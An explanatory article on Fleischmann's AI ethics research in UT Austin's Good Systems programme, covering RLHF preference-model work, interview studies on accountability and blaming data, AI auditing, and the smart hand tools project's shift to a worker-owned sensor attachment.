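### Brad Knox and AI alignment

The programme's main work on AI alignment developed separately from Fleischmann's human-values research. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. In 2024 the computer scientist Brad Knox began leading a new alignment theme meant to connect the six core projects. Good Systems' *Three Researchers to Focus on Cross-Cutting Themes in Ethical AI* describes his speciality as how people can specify aligned reward functions.

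A reward function gives the score that a learning program tries to maximise. Writing a good one by hand is difficult, so researchers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The program then works out a reward function that would explain their choices and learns to score well on it.

The second step depends on an assumption about how people choose. Suppose someone watches two short clips of driving. In one, a car gets a long way on an empty road despite some careless turns. In the other, a car covers less ground in heavy traffic but makes no mistakes. A viewer who cares about results will prefer the first clip, and one who cares about good decisions will prefer the second. If the program assumes the wrong kind of viewer, it will draw the wrong conclusion from sincere answers. Knox and several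 colleagues studied such assumptions in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead explores how to bring people's choices closer to what a program assumes.

Good Systems helped to pay for both papers, alongside federal agencies, companies and, for the second, Open Philanthropy. That funding does not mean they came from Fleischmann's research. In a Future of Life Institute profile, Knox traces his interest in this area to early work on learning from human feedback and describes the central question as how people can tell AI what they want. Good Systems also included technical work of this kind from the start. One of its ten first-year projects, by Scott Niekum, Ravi Srinivasan and Peter Stone, taught robots to imitate people while taking account of risk.

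The two lines of research have since moved a little closer. Good Systems also supported *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), whose subject is plainly social. Knox now co-leads the AI+Human Objectives Initiative with a linguist and a philosopher, and Strover is one of its faculty members. The initiative has its own outside grant, dated to November 2025 in Good Systems' *Cross-Cutting Themes*.

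### Whose values?

Even a perfect survey of what everyone in Austin values would not show whether those values are good, or whose should take priority when they conflict. Calling the values "broadly accepted" obscures this. Nearly everyone accepts justice and equality as words, but people disagree about what they require. In Fleischmann's own research, for example, supporters and opponents of net neutrality both appealed to innovation, wealth and independence, but wanted opposite rules. The programme knew this too, since it wrote in its 2020 report, a few pages after the phrase "broadly accepted values", that values differ between groups.

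Researchers who want to build values into software have made the same criticism. In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (2020), Fish and Stark write that definitions of values "will always be contested" among the groups that affect a system or are affected by it. They want designers to examine their own part in the process and to accept that a formal model is sometimes the wrong tool.

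Knox's line of research faces a related challenge. Alignment researchers commonly assume that people's preferences adequately represent their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this on several grounds. Some values have no common scale, so no single score can capture them. People also construct preferences as they go, sometimes in response to the question. The first problem affects Fleischmann's approach less, because a list of separate values doesn't need a common scale. The second applies to interviews and surveys as much as to comparisons of video clips.

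Defenders of value-sensitive design can reply that Friedman and colleagues never treated whatever people value as good. *About VSD* explains that the method also separates designers' values from those of stakeholders. This makes it harder for designers to present their own preferences as what users want. The safeguard exposes disagreements but doesn't provide a rule for resolving them.

Fleischmann conceded much of the objection in advance. The essay acknowledges that philosophers still argue over whether to judge people by their intentions or by the consequences of their acts, and treats those thousands of years of argument as something to build on. In the launch interview, Fleischmann also promised to teach non-Western and feminist ethics alongside the usual canon. That gives students more ways to think about a problem, but probably doesn't reduce disagreement. The essay's better reply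 is that most harm comes from developers who never noticed they were making an ethical decision. If so, getting them to notice would do a lot of good before anyone settles what goodness is, though it would be less help to developers who have noticed and still have to choose.

Another answer is to let people choose for themselves. Atlas Wang, an engineer in the programme's project on public cameras, worked on a system that restricts who can see surveillance footage and for what purpose. In the 2025 annual report, Wang pointed out that people define privacy differently, and wanted individuals or communities to choose the level they were comfortable with. This would remove most of the conflict over a setting on one person's phone, but a street camera films everyone who walks past, so a community has to agree on its settings, and people who disagree with the decision will still be filmed.

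## What has Fleischmann's research on AI found since Good Systems began?

Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023), in *Locating the work of artificial intelligence ethics*, asked who identifies the ethical questions that AI systems raise, and how. From 26 interviews with people in AI research, law and policy, they concluded that personal values and professional commitments shape this work, and that people do much of it case by case, while working out what particular data and algorithms mean.

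If that is right, ethics work is bound to be uneven. A developer who cares about fairness may check whether a program works equally well for everyone, while a colleague with other interests and a deadline may not. Slota and colleagues argue that making sure AI does nothing unethical isn't enough, and that people need incentives to do ethics work. A panel unanimously chose the paper as ASIS&T's *AI SIG Best Paper of 2022*.

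How the researchers recruited and questioned the interviewees could explain some of the result. As in the 2009 modelling study, the interviewees were volunteers, and the researchers thought they had probably attracted people already interested in the ethics of AI. The interviewers also asked the technologists directly about conflicts between values, which would encourage them to describe their work in those terms.

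### One set of interviews

The 2023 paper and two others from the group are almost certainly based on the same set of interviews, so their agreement is not independent evidence. *Good systems, bad data?* (2020), by the same seven authors as the 2023 paper, reported on 26 interviews and announced a later paper on "AI ethics as work". *Many hands make many fingers to point* also reports 26 interviews, and its acknowledgements list the same 18 named participants and eight anonymous ones. The interviews were finished by October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

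*Many hands make many fingers to point* cites *Something New Versus Tried and True*, a 2021 paper on innovation by the same seven people. The 2021 paper's title recalls the conflict between innovation and reliability from the 2010 modelling study. Given its authors and date, the paper probably uses the same interviews, so it would be unwise to count it as separate evidence.

Cisco, the network equipment company, paid for the research, and one of the seven authors worked there. The study's ethics approval number begins with 2018, so the project seems to have started before Good Systems did. One participant is named Peter Stone, presumably the UT Austin computer scientist who worked on one of the programme's first projects.

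Eight of the 26 worked in technology, ten in policy and eight in law. The researchers interviewed the technologists first, using the value conflicts from the modelling research to prompt them to think about their own work. They then chose six uses of AI to discuss with the others: driverless cars, priority lists for organ transplants, call centres, bank loans, medical diagnosis and treatment, and criminal sentencing. This meant that the lawyers did not have to guess what AI could do, but also that the technologists' picture of AI shaped everyone else's interviews.

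### Blaming the data

Many interviewees blamed the data when AI systems caused harm. One technologist said that biased data will produce a biased result, and that the fault lies in data collection, which the person writing the algorithm can't control. A legal interviewee described models that worked badly for some racial groups because the training data included too few of their members. A manager at a company that sells computers said its website data came mostly from "technical geeks", since they are the ones who buy computers, but wasn't sure whether this mattered.

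Slota and colleagues thought this placed too little responsibility on everyone else. People also decide what a system is for, how to build it and how to act on its results, and a system with perfect data can still be misused. For example, a hospital with flawless records of how long transplant patients survive would still have to decide whether expected survival should count for more than time on the waiting list.

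Blaming the data is an easy habit to fall into. Fleischmann also traced the injustice to the data in his 2019 example of a program that predicts reoffending, and in a case like that the data are a large part of the problem. The interviews show what experts blame, but not whether they are right, because the researchers examined no code and mostly took people's accounts of their work at face value. The researchers also don't report how many of the 26 interviewees blamed the data, and they attribute none of their quotations to a policy interviewee, although that was the largest group.

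Interviewees felt they had just as little control over how the public interpreted their results. One researcher, whose paper was picked up by the press, was unprepared for readers who took single lines out of context. An interviewee from the legal field complained that people get their idea of AI from Hollywood, and said nobody would demand an ethics programme for Microsoft Word, because it has no sentience. Slota and colleagues argued that if only sentient software gets ethical attention, people will overlook the harm that ordinary software does.

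They would like AI to become as familiar as the car. Few drivers know how a factory builds one, but drivers and manufacturers broadly know their responsibilities, and enforced standards back them up. The comparison is helpful, though cars have had more than a century to reach that point and change more slowly than AI.

### Who answers for a failure?

In *Many hands make many fingers to point*, Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues reported that interviewees described the spread of responsibility across several parties as a barrier to accountability. Existing rules on responsibility and liability do not remove it. For example, if a bank's program wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank can blame the company that sold it the program, that company can blame the data supplier, and the supplier can reply that it never meant the data for lending. The applicant knows least about the system and so has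 the hardest time challenging it. The researchers concluded that an accountable system is one that people can question, challenge and adjust while it is in use.

This requires more than the transparency that Fleischmann and Wallace had studied among modellers. An applicant may understand exactly why the program rejected them and still have nobody to appeal to. The abstract of a Good Systems talk, *Many Hands Make Many Fingers to Point*, goes further and suggests that accountability depends less on how people build AI than on how they understand, regulate and contest it. That seems a little too strong, because a right of appeal comes from law or company policy but is of little use if the developer has built a system that keeps no record of the reasons for its decisions.

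### Auditors

One way to hold AI developers to account is to have someone else audit their systems. Tina Lassiter, a former technology lawyer, studied what AI auditing professionals think about the role of audits in relation to trust, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Tina Lassiter, PhD*. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the research. Fleischmann was her doctoral adviser, according to UT Austin iSchool's *Tina Lassiter*.

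Lassiter and Fleischmann published the resulting paper in 2024, according to Fleischmann's UT Austin profile. Its title contrasts two views of an audit, "something fast and cheap" and "a core element of building trust". The difference matters because outsiders can't easily tell a thorough audit from a quick one. A company that only wants a certificate has an incentive to choose the quick one, and the public may then trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

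Lassiter went on to compare countries. A dissertation completed in May 2026 covers algorithmic auditing in Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United States.

### Smart hand tools

Lassiter also worked on the smart hand tools project, the best example in Fleischmann's recent research of values affecting a design. Fleischmann leads the project, one of the six core projects of Good Systems. It aims to give skilled trade workers, such as welders, tools with sensors and AI that provide feedback as they work. Good Systems' *Smart Hand Tools* presents this as an alternative to automating their jobs. The tools are meant to make work safer, shorten training and suit people of many ages and abilities. Microsoft has helped pay for the project.

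The team started with welding. Good Systems' *Making Smart Tools Work for Everyone* lists a 2022 paper on what welders need to know and 2023 papers on deaf welders and on welding instructors. Later papers cover City of Austin workers, their supervisors, and union apprentices. *Works for Me* (2024), by Collier, Fleischmann and colleagues, describes two prototypes developed from interviews with instructors, students, workers and supervisors: an augmented-reality welding simulator and a rotary tool with AI.

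Before a hand tool can give a worker useful feedback, it has to recognise what the worker is doing. Engineers can train a program to do this with sensor readings from known tasks, but recording enough people at work takes a long time. New, Salazar and colleagues therefore supplemented human data with synthetic data in *Design, Development, and Testing of a Smart Hand Tool* (2024). An earlier paper, *Using human and robot synthetic data for training smart hand tools* (2023), explains how robots can help produce such data.

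#### From the tool to an attachment

The readings a drill uses to identify someone's task can also show an employer how fast that person works and how often they stop. Fleischmann said in the 2026 Good Systems interview that the team originally planned to build the AI into the tool, and that user research soon showed them how much data privacy and ownership mattered. Fleischmann gave the example of logistics companies that hand workers smartphones and then use the phones to track things like the length of bathroom breaks.

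The team decided that the final product should be an attachment that clips onto a drill, not a drill with AI built in. Employers usually supply the tools, so they would usually own a drill with built-in AI and be well placed to claim its data. A worker could own an attachment, use it on the employer's drill and take it home after work.

The engineers had another reason to like the new design. Good Systems' 2025 annual report describes a "Prototype Sensing Unit" that fits drills, saws and other rotary tools, and gives this wider use as its advantage over the earlier design. That passage doesn't mention ownership. Looking back in 2026, Fleischmann may therefore have made the story simpler than it was.

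Earlier evidence supports Fleischmann, however. In *AI as an Emancipatory Technology*, Collier, Lassiter and colleagues (2024) interviewed supervisors of the city's skilled trade workers and discussed combining AI with data cooperatives, organisations through which members control their data together. They warned that new technology had often left such workers under their employers' control. The team was clearly thinking about who controls the data by January 2024, when they presented the paper. The attachment was most likely chosen because it was easier to use widely and for a worker to own.

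#### What the workers said

The fullest of the user studies is *Workers Who Care* (2025), by McCullough, Fleischmann, Greenberg and Lassiter. They held interviews, focus groups and design workshops with City of Austin workers and supervisors. According to Good Systems' summary, workers in these trades keep people safe through small, daily acts of care, such as mentoring newcomers, looking after their tools and telling each other clearly what they are doing. The researchers and workers then developed ideas for tools to support this care, with safety alerts, training simulations and performance feedback.

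An engineer working alone would probably have thought of safety alerts too. The study's more useful implication is that the tool has limits. If people learn a trade partly from a mentor who looks out for them, a device that takes over the teaching could weaken the relationship that keeps them safe.

McCullough, Needle and colleagues studied union apprentices in *"AI Is Not Gonna Take Our Jobs"* (2025). In a project poster, *Data sensors for safety, but not surveillance*, Fleischmann, Greenberg and colleagues report that the apprentices did not worry about AI replacing them and thought smart tools could improve safety. The apprentices were wary of surveillance at work and stressed that workers should have a say in how the technology is designed.

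The poster also presents a follow-up with a wider group of unionised workers, 36 in a survey and 18 in interviews. Some saw benefits. One said the data would help them learn from each attempt and do better on the next, and another thought that data from many people could improve training. But a third expected a confrontation if two building sites had the same tools and very different numbers.

The survey asked workers with whom they would be comfortable sharing anonymised data from their tools. The options included top management, direct supervisors, co-workers and union representatives, and no more than 14 of the 36 workers chose any one of them. Unions helped recruit the participants, so these workers may have been more alert to monitoring than non-union workers.

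Fleischmann and colleagues write that these results "validate the decision" to make the sensor removable. The survey supports the new design but did not prompt it, because they had already made the decision.

#### Does the tool work?

The sensing unit works, at least as a prototype, and can record the electric current a drill draws from moment to moment. According to the 2025 annual report, it can also identify the type of tool and recognise particular tasks. The team also tried four machine-learning methods for judging a person's skill with a rotary tool, and all four could distinguish novices from experts. The methods were worse at ranking the experts, whose performance varied less.

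Skill detection could show apprentices what to practise, but managers would also want it for comparing staff. A worker who owns the attachment can in principle keep the results private, but an employer could make sharing them a condition of the job. Workers can remove the attachment, but it would take a union agreement or a law to protect those who refuse to use it.

None of this work tested a working product on the job. Fleischmann and colleagues still list having workers try the tool and give feedback as a future step. In August 2026 Fleischmann was still describing plans, including an interface that would let workers use AI coding tools to add their own features. Values have changed the design, but nobody has yet shown that the new design serves workers better than the old one would have.

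### The jobs that seemed most at risk

The project began with a different worry about which jobs AI threatened. Good Systems' *Where Sparks Fly* (2023) presented smart tools as a challenge to the common story that automation destroys jobs, and cited a Gallup poll in which 75% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. In the 2026 interview, Fleischmann admitted having thought that blue-collar jobs were probably the most at risk, and said they had not foreseen how far generative AI would threaten knowledge work. Fleischmann now believes that skilled trade workers have better job security than "us knowledge workers".

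By 2025, the apprentices had reached much the same view about their own jobs. People who have just committed years to learning a trade have a reason to be optimistic about it, so their confidence is weak evidence about the labour market. The researchers had set out to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, but the workers they talked to were more concerned about being watched.

Fleischmann's change of mind also raises the question of whether the project can meet its original aims of both keeping jobs secure and reducing the training they require. Shorter training would open the trades to more people, which is good, but it would also make each worker easier to replace. That could weaken skilled workers' bargaining power, which they have partly because their skills are scarce.

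### From the people who build to the people who use

The modelling studies included only modellers, while the newer research includes lawyers, policymakers, auditors, and workers who would be affected by a smart tool. This has made a practical difference. Privacy was one of the concerns that Fleischmann credits with changing the tool, and a team that relied on the meta-inventory could easily have missed it.

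The methods have changed less. The researchers still mostly ask people what they think, though they now also run workshops where workers help to design something. These methods are a good way to find out what a team has overlooked, but they can't show whether paying attention to values makes a system safer, fairer or more useful. In 2026 Fleischmann published a chapter, *The Mutual Alignment of AI and Society*, which the UT Austin profile lists as part of the collection *Degrees of Change*.

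Fleischmann claimed in the 2026 interview that people probably won't adopt a technology that meets their needs in a way that goes against their values. The smart tools would be a good way to test this, because the team has worked on both designs. The team could give some crews a tool with the AI built in and others the attachment, then measure after six months how many people still used each one, how much data they had chosen to share, and how many injuries there had been. If the built-in tool did just as well with workers who had objected to it in interviews, what people say they value would be a poorer guide to design than Fleischmann has long assumed.
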